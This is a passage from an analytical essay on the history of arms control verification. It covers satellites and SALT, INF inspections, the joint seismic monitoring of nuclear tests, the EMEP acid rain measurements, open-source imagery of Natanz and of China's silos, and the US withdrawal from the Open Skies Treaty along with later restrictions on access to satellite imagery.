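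The article never mentions satellites. The United States still would not admit that it had spy satellites, and the phrase "national technical means" let both governments protect theirs without acknowledging them. The secrecy made it harder to reassure Congress and the public that anyone could check the treaty. In May 1969 NASA had proposed a separate, unclassified satellite solely to check compliance. If secret satellites detected a violation, the government could have used the open one to challenge it. The administration didn't accept the idea. The proposal was probably the closest the Cold War came to open-source monitoring, though a government would still have run the satellite.

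The arms control analyst Michael Krepon traces the non-interference clause through later agreements, including SALT II, the INF Treaty and New START. New START's version of the clause ended when the treaty expired in 2026. In SALT I, though, the ban on concealment covered fairly little, and a declassified NRO study of verification concluded that it covered a declining share of the things that affected strategic stability.

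### Launchers stayed level while warheads multiplied

Limiting only what satellites could see had a drawback. SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, just as both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. These warheads are known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), and the Soviet SS-18 could carry ten. Both sides added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without needing more silos.

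Negotiators considered a ban on testing MIRVs, the most important new weapon. One difficulty was that American spy satellites dropped their film back to Earth in capsules, and HEXAGON carried four of them. A ban on releasing several objects in space would have covered the capsules as well as the warheads, grounding the satellites that were supposed to check the treaty. The NRO tried to write a definition that separated the capsules from the warheads and failed. The United States was also ahead in MIRVs and began deploying them in 1970, so it might have refused a ban anyway.

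SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, dealt with part of the problem through a counting rule. The United States argued that nobody could tell how many warheads a missile in a silo was carrying, so the parties should assume the largest number observed in its flight tests (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Soviet Union eventually agreed to this rule, which relied on tests that each side could watch from outside.

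### Seven years without ratification

The US Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments broadly kept to the main limits. In 1985 Ronald Reagan decided to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over one of the limits. In May 1986 he announced that the limits would no longer bind American decisions, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded one of them.

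This is the best Cold War evidence that monitoring from outside can help sustain unratified limits. But years of negotiation, not monitoring, had produced those limits, along with counting rules and agreed starting figures. The informal arrangement also achieved less than the treaty would have, because the Soviet Union never made the cut of about 250 launchers that SALT II required. Satellites did not settle the arguments over compliance either. Photographs could not resolve two of the main American charges, that a Soviet missile was a forbidden new type and that Moscow was encrypting data from its flight tests.

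### Why the INF Treaty needed inspectors

In the 1970s American officials asked for "adequate" verification, which the CIA's *SALT II* took to mean enough to protect the substance of the agreement. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, a stricter test that emphasised on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. Washington raised its requirements even though the satellites were no less capable than before.

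The weapons were also harder to monitor. The Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Many of these were on mobile launchers that could move at night. Under a total ban, even a small hidden force would matter. And the Soviet Union built one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, in the same factory as the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar.

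In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended having no inspections at all.

The final treaty confined inspectors mainly to listed sites and stationed monitors outside one missile factory in each country. It also made missiles easier to see from above. Six times a year, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base and leave the missiles in the open for twelve hours.

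Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about inspections too, and had come to see them as more embarrassing than dangerous. In a related 1986 debate about forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were, but the Politburo overruled him.

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites for verification in 1972, but this did not stop them from accepting inspectors in 1987. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that inspections covered intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The stepping-stone hypothesis would predict this order, but it is only weak evidence because the leaders and the weapons had also changed by 1987.

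### Politics and timing

In Moric's reading, satellites made verification possible once political conditions allowed a deal, but they did not drive the political decisions behind arms control. The atmospheric test ban supports this view, since the monitoring was ready four years before political conditions allowed the ban.

CIA director Richard Helms gave satellites more credit. In 1972 he said that confidence in intelligence estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the SALT negotiations and sign the resulting agreement. He was speaking at the opening of a CORONA museum display, so he may have overstated their role. Inlow's papers on HEXAGON are better evidence, because they influenced a decision at the time. So are the records of the Freeze, in which American officials concluded that they could not check a deal without inspections they themselves did not want.

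These two readings conflict less than they seem to. If Washington would still have insisted on inspections in 1972 without satellites, then satellites raised the chance of an agreement, which is all the stepping-stone hypothesis requires. But they could do this only when leaders already wanted a deal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage all at once. Because of satellites, all of these supporters could expect compliance to be checked, but they wanted the treaty for other reasons.

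Domestic politics may explain more of the timing. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political change at home makes a rival's intentions harder to read. A new leader or public unrest can create this uncertainty, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better. States that used to cooperate informally then hedge by signing formal agreements with light monitoring. If they used to expect cheating, they now see some chance of cooperation and may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

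The INF Treaty fits the second pattern well. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in that year's elections meant. In September 1987 American officials met Reagan in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and how much verification to demand. Three months later the two governments signed the treaty, which provided for inspections.

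SALT I is a more awkward case. The two sides expected the worst of each other, yet they agreed to no inspections, and Brezhnev had been in power for more than seven years when they signed. The upheaval in Moscow had come in October 1964, when Khrushchev fell. An administrative history of ACDA, the American arms control agency, records that its director had a list of subjects to raise with the new leaders by late November. One case can't refute a claim about averages, and this opening may have led nowhere because American officials had just concluded that they had no acceptable way to check a freeze.

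## Has evidence gathered by independent scientists and campaigners led to agreements?

Governments did most of the monitoring under the Cold War treaties. But scientists, campaigners and research groups have also collected evidence about weapons and pollution, and some of it has helped to produce agreements, most clearly when governments commissioned or at least permitted the work. Evidence that outsiders gather without permission, as most open-source analysts do today, has a much weaker record of producing agreements.

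### Twenty years of preparing for a test ban

The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, and seismologists kept working on how to detect them. Experts occasionally met in Geneva to compare results. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that after a meeting in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976, the international disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries.

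The group's job was to design a worldwide system for sharing seismic data, and it tested its designs in three large trials. In 1984 the participants mainly exchanged short measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength. In 1991 they also exchanged the much larger recordings of the waves themselves. The third trial began in January 1995, with more than 50 countries taking part and a prototype data centre in Virginia. By the time the centre closed in 2000, its analysts had catalogued 99,212 seismic events.

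For most of this period no one was negotiating a full test ban. The Carter administration broke off talks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration did not resume them. When negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in 1994, the negotiators' mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required them to take the group's work into account. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, they drew on it heavily. Ringdal has an interest in saying this, since he was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, but the transfer of the prototype's software to the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna supports the claim.

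The group's work doesn't explain why the treaty came in 1996. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, and the United States stopped in 1992. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) dates serious progress in the talks to 1995, when governments extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Once governments wanted a ban, though, they had a tested design for its seismic network, and they finished the text in under three years, which would have been hard if they had started from nothing.

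This is strong evidence that shared technical work can help governments reach an agreement, but weak evidence about open-source monitoring, because the work depended on the consent of governments, which appointed the experts and agreed to send the data.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was much more independent. In the mid-1980s one of its physicists, Thomas Cochran, was trying to count secret American nuclear tests and thought of placing seismometers around the Nevada test site. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls realising that nobody would fund this, because it would look like a favour to the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested monitoring both countries.

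Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing in the summer of 1985. The Reagan administration declined to join him, saying nobody could verify a moratorium. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Cochran proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations near each country's main test site. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement within days.

The NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station was working by 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) describes how the American seismologists brought their first recordings to a scientists' conference in Moscow that July, which included a session with Gorbachev. The recordings showed earthquakes but no tests.

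*Crowd-Sourcing the Treaty Verification Problem* (Aftergood, 2015) presents the project as an early model of public arms control monitoring. But unlike an analyst buying satellite images, the NRDC needed permission at almost every step. The US government had to license the export of the equipment. Cochran (1987) wrote in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the Academy's vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, had obtained Soviet government approval by the day of the signing. In 2026, however, Cochran said that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

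When the Americans arrived with 20 tons of equipment, they learned that they could not go to the test site. They were able to set up nearby only after Cochran agreed in writing that the project didn't need to record nuclear tests. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew in before each explosion and had the instruments switched off and sealed. Over the first few tests, the stations were not operating about half the time. Cochran argued that the project could still serve its purpose, which was to show that such stations could detect secret tests. The NRDC was also now getting advance notice of Soviet explosions.

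The American government was obstructive too. It gave the visiting Soviet seismologists visas for only seven days. It also barred them from the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the government's own measuring technique.

### What the stations could add to an argument about yields

The technique mattered because of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed it in 1974, promising to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified it, though both said they were observing it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

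Those accusations depended on how seismologists turned the size of a seismic wave into the size of an explosion. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

$$M = A + B\log q + \text{bias correction}$$

Here $M$ is the measured magnitude, $q$ is the yield in kilotons, and $A$ and $B$ are constants from past tests. The bias correction allows for the rock beneath each test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the cooler rock under Kazakhstan does, so a bomb exploded in Kazakhstan looks bigger than the same bomb in Nevada. American scientists had known about this since the 1960s, when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons. Yet in 1977 the US Air Force's advisers recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, so large Soviet tests kept appearing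 to break the limit.

There was also random error. With the usual method, 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, which seismologists called a factor-of-two uncertainty. Combining independent methods narrows the range. If each of $Z$ methods has an uncertainty factor of $K$, the combined factor is

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

Combining three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5, or a range of 100 to 225 kilotons for a 150-kiloton explosion. Stations inside the Soviet Union made combining methods more practical because they could detect types of seismic wave that are faint at long distances.

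The NRDC's stations could also help correct the bias. A seismic wave weakens by the same amount in either direction between two sites, so recordings made in Kazakhstan of Nevada tests would help calibrate recordings made in Nevada of Kazakh tests. Cochran reported in 1987 that the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

The 1974 treaty had offered a more direct solution. The two governments would exchange geological data and the true yields of some past tests, but only once they ratified it. Senators withheld approval because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so they never got the information they needed. This shows the risk of leaving the exchange of baseline data until after an agreement takes effect.

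### The Joint Verification Experiment

*The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by Ifft, one of the American negotiators of 1974, describes a bargain that Reagan offered Gorbachev in 1986. The two governments would first improve the treaty's verification and then discuss further limits on testing. As part of this they held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each government measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists did so in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both governments had to consent, since the visitors lowered a cable into a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable at a speed that indicated the yield.

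The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990, and it entered into force that December. Its new rules let each side measure the other's larger explosions with CORRTEX and record some tests at three seismic stations inside the other's territory.

Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* credits the NRDC with prompting the governments to act. This is plausible because the private stations came first and drew a lot of publicity. But Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to watch a CORRTEX demonstration in the spring of 1986, so his administration probably didn't get the idea from the NRDC. The project's influence on in-country monitoring is easier to trace. After the Soviet Union admitted the NRDC's instruments, a consortium of American universities negotiated a much larger network there, of about 20 planned stations. *The paradox of state strength* (2009)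 also finds that international disarmament advocates had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on testing in the 1980s.

Van der Vink and Paine are much more critical of the government's experiment. CORRTEX works only if the country carrying out the test allows preparations at the site, so it can't detect a secret explosion. They think American officials who opposed a complete ban promoted CORRTEX partly to stall. Paine worked for the NRDC, but they also quote a former Pentagon official who described this reasoning openly. CORRTEX also wasn't clearly more accurate than seismic measurement. At the Nevada experiment it reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons for a test that American officials said was below 150, while Soviet seismologists measured 140 from a distance. If van der Vink and Paine are right, the work that helped complete a modest treaty also delayed a more ambitious one.

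### Acid rain and a shared set of measurements

European governments also relied on shared measurements when they negotiated over acid rain. In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from other countries was acidifying Scandinavian lakes and rivers. Some of those countries were sceptical. Eleven Western European countries then studied the problem together through the OECD, an organisation of industrial democracies, and in 1977 they reported that sulphur did cross borders in large quantities.

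The OECD study had left out the Soviet bloc. In the same year, governments from both sides of the Iron Curtain set up a wider network, called EMEP, under a United Nations commission. National stations measure pollutants in air and rain, and governments report their emissions. Modellers combine these figures with weather records to estimate how much of one country's pollution lands in another. People in the field call the resulting tables "blame matrices".

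In 1979 more than 30 countries signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set no emissions targets but committed its members to developing EMEP further. In the 1985 sulphur protocol, 21 countries promised to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount crossing their borders by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The cross-border option suited the Soviet Union, which could concentrate its cuts near its western border. That option also made the shared model essential, because no single instrument can measure how much sulphur leaves a country.

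Politics also mattered. The convention grew partly out of détente, because Leonid Brezhnev had proposed East–West cooperation on the environment and both sides wanted a visible result. West Germany dropped its opposition to emission cuts in 1982, after reports that its forests were dying. Several governments had already adopted the 30 per cent target, a round number that didn't come from EMEP's calculations. Britain had the same data as the other governments but refused to sign up to the target.

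The data had a more direct effect on the next sulphur protocol, in 1994. Negotiators used EMEP's estimates and maps of how much acid different soils and lakes could tolerate to set a separate target for each country. This time Britain signed. This is the clearest case here of a shared baseline being used to set the terms of an agreement, but governments had paid for that baseline and had been contributing to it for 17 years.

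### Natanz and the long road to the Iran deal

The satellite images of Natanz are closer to modern open-source monitoring, because nobody needed Iran's permission to take or publish them. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including one at Natanz that it described as a fuel plant. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published commercial images of the site. It correctly concluded that Iran was building a plant to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. Such a plant can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs.

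Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw centrifuges already in place. The agency had asked Iran about the site in September 2002, after the opposition group's announcement, so the images didn't start the process, but they may have made it harder for Iran to put off the visit. Inspectors also learned things no satellite could have shown them. Later in 2003, for example, samples from Natanz revealed particles of highly enriched uranium.

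Iran soon agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, but the arrangement broke down within about two years. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and Iran installed thousands of centrifuges. Serious progress came only in 2013, after secret talks with the United States and the election of Hassan Rouhani as Iran's president. The final deal, in July 2015, limited Iran to about 5,000 working centrifuges at Natanz for ten years and gave IAEA inspectors extensive access.

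The deal came more than twelve years after the images. The negotiators took their baseline from the inspectors' counts of centrifuges and uranium, and sanctions and elections explain the timing far better than the images do. The images probably helped to establish publicly that there was a problem to negotiate about, but it is hard to credit them with much more.

### Watching a treaty after governments have signed it

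Campaigners were central to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Aid workers and human rights groups had documented the injuries that mines caused, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines used this evidence to press for a complete ban. The evidence supported the case for a treaty but contained little information about how to verify one.

The treaty has little verification of its own. Members must report each year on their stockpiles and mined areas. They can ask one another for explanations and, if enough of them agree, send a fact-finding mission, but there are no routine inspections. In 1998 the campaign created Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers who publish regular reports on how countries, including non-members, are behaving.

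Landmine Monitor started after the treaty was agreed, so it can't have caused the treaty, and negotiators can't have been counting on it when they accepted weak verification. It has made the treaty easier to enforce, since its researchers can ask questions that diplomats would prefer to avoid. In 2013, after journalists and campaigners had reported mine-laying by Yemeni forces, Yemen admitted to the other members that it had violated the treaty. The reports carried weight because Yemen had promised not to use mines when it joined the treaty.

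Good monitoring has not kept every country in the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. They did so openly, so researchers had no hidden violation to find.

### Did talks follow the discovery of China's silos?

Independent analysts found the first two of China's three large silo fields in the summer of 2021. Decker Eveleth, working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute in California, identified the field near Yumen in commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, reported the second, near Hami, a few weeks later. A researcher at the US Air Force's Air University then described the third.

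Some talks followed. In November 2021 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed starting talks on strategic stability, and in November 2023 American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss arms control. The officials did not agree to limit silos or missiles, and China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

The Washington meeting came more than two years after the discovery, and the talks ended over a different issue, so they are at best weak evidence that open-source monitoring is a stepping stone to formal agreements.

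### Giving independent monitors an official role

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the first atomic bomb, wanted treaties to give citizens a formal part in verification, which in 1992 he called societal verification. A treaty would give people the right and the duty to report violations by their own government, and would protect them when they did. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report, describes two kinds of monitor he had in mind. Scientists and other insiders might notice suspicious recruitment or purchases. People outside the nuclear complex might notice construction, transport or effects on the local environment.

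Insiders could reveal things that satellites can't, such as what a laboratory is working on. But reporting is often most dangerous in the states with the most to hide, whatever a treaty promises. During negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, some participants proposed a clause based on Rotblat's idea, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

Public treaty monitoring needs less from governments. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government on defence, used this term in a 2014 report that Aftergood summarises. It refers to monitoring with commercial satellites, phone cameras, radiation detectors and other sensors that the public can use. The panel thought these could add to the evidence available for checking treaties, but warned about honest mistakes and deliberate fakes. A photograph is no more reliable because a hundred people share it, so analysts need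 independent sources. Governments also need to be careful about encouraging volunteers, because some countries may treat them as spies.

Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, used commercial images and other public information to study nuclear test sites in China, Russia, North Korea and the United States over about nine months. They found no sign that any of the four countries was about to return to full-scale testing, but they could not exclude very small nuclear experiments, which look much the same from above as tests with ordinary explosives.

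Governments would still make the final judgement, but in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues expect independent groups to have more influence on the debates beforehand.

### Why some evidence fed an agreement

Accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the cases. The analysts were right about Natanz and about the silo fields, while the Group of Scientific Experts and EMEP both worked with large uncertainties for years. Consent fits the pattern better:

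| Evidence | Did collecting it need government consent? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Yes | Its work shaped the CTBT's seismic network |
| NRDC stations, 1986 | Yes | More stations in the Soviet Union, and a disputed role in ratification |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes | Ratification of the threshold treaty |
| EMEP, from 1977 | Yes | Sulphur limits in 1985 and more precise ones in 1994 |
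| Natanz images, 2002 | No | Inspections within months, and a lasting deal only in 2015 |
| Landmine Monitor, from 1998 | Mostly no | Public pressure to keep an existing treaty |
| Chinese silo images, 2021 | No | One meeting on arms control and no limits |

When both sides in a joint project help choose the instruments and share the data, neither can easily dismiss the results later. The experts also get to know the people who will advise the negotiators. Satellite analysts working alone have neither advantage, and the country they are watching may treat them as part of a hostile campaign.

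But governments tend to consent to monitoring when they are already interested in an agreement. Gorbachev wanted a test ban before the American seismologists arrived, which helps explain both the stations and the later treaty. So we can't conclude from the table that joint monitoring causes agreements, or that monitoring without consent fails to cause them.

Another experiment by the NRDC and the Soviet Academy suggests how much governments' wishes matter. In July 1989 they tested whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Cochran thought the best was a Soviet detector, which could detect warheads from a helicopter flying alongside the ship. Many of the same people took part, and the experiment had Soviet consent. But the United States was ahead in sea-launched cruise missiles and did not want to limit them, and the State Department had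 already said it was not interested in such an experiment. No treaty with checks of this kind followed. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written for people who want to apply nuclear lessons to AI, also regards politics as the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification.

These cases also give too favourable a picture of independent evidence. Historians and campaigners remember the projects that came before a treaty, and few people write about a seismic station or satellite images that changed nothing. Much of the seismology story comes from participants, including Cochran, Console, Ifft and Ringdal. They know details that nobody else does, but they also have a motive to believe that their work mattered.

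The choice of which countries to watch creates a further bias. The workshop report on societal verification warns of a "selective gaze", in which analysts, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, concentrate on countries that their own governments already distrust. Monitoring without consent may therefore have a weak record partly because Iran and China are difficult to deal with.

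## Has outside monitoring weakened support for formal agreements?

The clearest case in which better outside monitoring may have weakened support for an agreement is the United States' withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Some supporters of withdrawal argued that satellites had made the treaty's observation flights redundant. That argument probably made the treaty easier to give up, but complaints about Russia mattered much more. The satellite images that were supposed to replace the flights have also proved easy for Washington to withhold.

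The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the visiting country had to give 72 hours' notice, and officials from the host country joined the flight. The host could ask for a different route because of weather or safety, but it couldn't put any area off limits. The cameras could resolve details of about 30 centimetres. Both countries received the images, and other members could buy copies. By October 2019 the members had made 1,500 flights.

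*Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now* (Brookes, 2020) points out that the treaty didn't limit any weapons. The case can therefore show whether outside monitoring replaced cooperative monitoring, but not whether it replaced limits on weapons.

### The American case for leaving

Woolf (2019), in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*, told Congress that when the Senate considered the treaty in 1992, experts and officials broadly agreed that the United States would learn little from the treaty's observation flights. They reasoned that the United States and Russia both already had capable reconnaissance satellites. They still supported the treaty because most of the other members had no satellites, and the United States would benefit if those countries felt safer.

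Redundancy alone therefore can't explain why the United States left 28 years later. By 2019, critics could also point to commercial satellites, which in principle anyone could use. In *Washington Debates Role of Satellites in Open Skies Treaty* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Todd Harrison, an aerospace expert at a Washington think tank, said that commercial satellites now matched the treaty's 30-centimetre limit and that technology had overtaken the treaty. But he didn't want the United States to leave, and suggested that it retire its own observation aircraft and join flights on other members' planes.

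Senator Tom Cotton wanted the United States to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The American Conservative's *The Stupidity of Quitting the Open Skies Treaty* quotes him calling the flights "a redundant capability". In a statement on the withdrawal, his office compared the treaty to a VHS recorder and welcomed saving nearly a quarter of a billion dollars on new aircraft.

Even Cotton relied mostly on other arguments. In October 2019, Cruz and Cotton (2019) gave the Senate ten reasons for leaving the treaty in *Calling for the withdrawal of the United States from the Open Skies*. Eight concerned Russian violations or spying, and one concerned the cost. Only one was that the United States gained no significant extra intelligence from the treaty. That reason referred to technology the US government had developed itself, so it had little to do with commercial satellites.

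The Trump administration's official reasons were also about Russia. Since 2014 Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It had also barred flights near part of its border with Georgia, and in September 2019 it refused a flight over a large military exercise. The Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* lists these violations and says Russia might be using the flights to choose targets, but it doesn't call the flights redundant.

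The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty* reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The offer suggests that the administration still saw value in the flights, since Russian compliance would not have mattered if satellites had made them worthless. But the offer may not have been sincere. When reporters asked what Russia would have to do, a senior official said the government would deal with that when it arose.

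Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, gives other reasons to doubt that Russia's compliance record fully explains the withdrawal. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, but the United States still gave notice of withdrawal three months later. From 2005 to 2017 the State Department's public reports expressed serious concerns about Russian compliance without formally finding a violation. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration drafted in full, formally found Russia in violation. No other member thought the violations serious enough to endanger the treaty.

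Open Skies was also the third arms control agreement the administration left, after the Iran nuclear deal and the INF Treaty. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames domestic politics that punish compromise with foreign adversaries, and notes that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew. An administration that generally disliked such agreements might well have left Open Skies regardless of its satellite capabilities.

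Redundancy probably mattered most in the argument about cost. The two American aircraft were nearly 60 years old, and in 2017 they completed only 64 per cent of their scheduled flights over Russia. Replacing them would cost about $250 million, which was hard to justify when the government already had most of the photographs.

American satellites also made an equal exchange of flights look like a bad deal. Some Pentagon and intelligence officials feared that Russia's new digital cameras would help it make up for weaknesses in its own satellites. If so, the same flight was worth more to Russia than to the United States. Better outside monitoring could plausibly weaken support for a reciprocal agreement in this way, because the side that sees more on its own gains less from mutual access. But the fear may have been exaggerated. Woolf notes that the Russian cameras used commercially available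 technology and stayed within the treaty's limits, and the United States had made nearly 200 flights over Russia, while Russia had made about 70 over the United States.

### What the allies wanted to keep

Before the announcement, the administration consulted its allies, partly through a written questionnaire, and they supported continued American membership. Afterwards, eleven European governments, including France and Germany, expressed regret and said they would keep using the treaty. Poland was more sympathetic to Washington, saying that efforts to bring Russia back into compliance had failed. None of the allies indicated that they would also leave.

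The flights were not redundant for most of them. SWP (2020), a German research institute, argued that national satellites could not replace the flights because only a few members had any. Brookes, who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation and accepted most of the complaints about Russia, added that regularly buying new commercial images might cost these governments too much. But France and Germany had their own reconnaissance satellites and still wanted to stay, so cost and access can't have been the only reasons.

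Another reason was that members could share the photographs freely. In 2014, as Russia moved into Crimea and eastern Ukraine, members made 22 flights over Ukraine and south-western Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty* explains that European governments could pass the pictures to one another without the usual delays over declassifying intelligence. FIIA's *Turbulence in arms control*, a Finnish analysis, makes the same point. Governments usually can't share satellite data this way, because they want to keep their satellites' capabilities secret.

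Members could also trust that the pictures were genuine. They approved the sensors in advance and downloaded the images after each flight with certified equipment so that nobody could alter them. Commercial images have no such agreed procedure. Steffan Watkins, a Canadian expert on the treaty, argued that its purpose was to confirm suspicions with proof everyone had already agreed to accept, more than to catch a country in the act.

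The American government recognised that its allies would lose something when it left the Open Skies treaty, and the Department of Defense promised to explore ways of giving them extra imagery. Senator James Inhofe said in Aviation Week's *How U.S. Open Skies Exit Could Undermine Arms Control* that this would be critical for allies in Eastern Europe. But the treaty gave its members a right to fly and to keep their photographs, whereas an ally receiving American images depended on American goodwill.

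The remaining members soon lost their flights over Russia as well. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, records that Moscow demanded that they promise in writing not to pass data on flights over Russia to Washington or close American bases in Europe to Russian aircraft. In January 2021 Russia announced that it was leaving too, complaining of a lack of progress, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2026).

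### Did the replacement hold?

Ukraine had used the treaty when it felt most threatened. It invited members to fly over its territory in 2014, and again in December 2018 after Russia attacked its ships near the Kerch Strait. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, it relied heavily on satellite images, including commercial ones that the US government had bought and shared through an online portal.

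In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency shut Ukraine out of its portal. Ukrainian forces lost access to images from the American company Maxar on 6 March, according to a Ukrainian military source in Seyler's *Russia conducts massive aerial attack on Ukraine overnight* (2025). Maxar confirmed that Washington had suspended the Ukrainian accounts, according to DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* links the return of access to talks in Jeddah on 11 March, where the United States agreed to resume its support.

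The cut-off was short and only partial. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) cites several industry sources who said the government had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine, so Ukraine could probably still have bought images elsewhere. But the cut-off showed that Washington could withdraw this kind of help more quickly than it could leave Open Skies, which required six months' notice.

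The restrictions of 2026 affected the public too. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how they grew after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February. Journalists and researchers relied heavily on the American company Planet Labs, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day. Planet tightened access in three steps:

- On 6 March it held back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days.
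- On 11 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran.
- On 4 April it began withholding images indefinitely, going back to about 9 March, with exceptions case by case.

Planet told its customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the Iran war indefinitely, Reuters reported (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). In July Planet reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which documented damage to almost 800 Iranian military sites (Кенер 2026, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*). On 12 November Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report that the administration was putting new pressure on imagery companies. By the end of the month Planet was again limiting images of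 the Middle East at Washington's request, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, where such images help to establish harm to civilians (Euronews 2026, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*).

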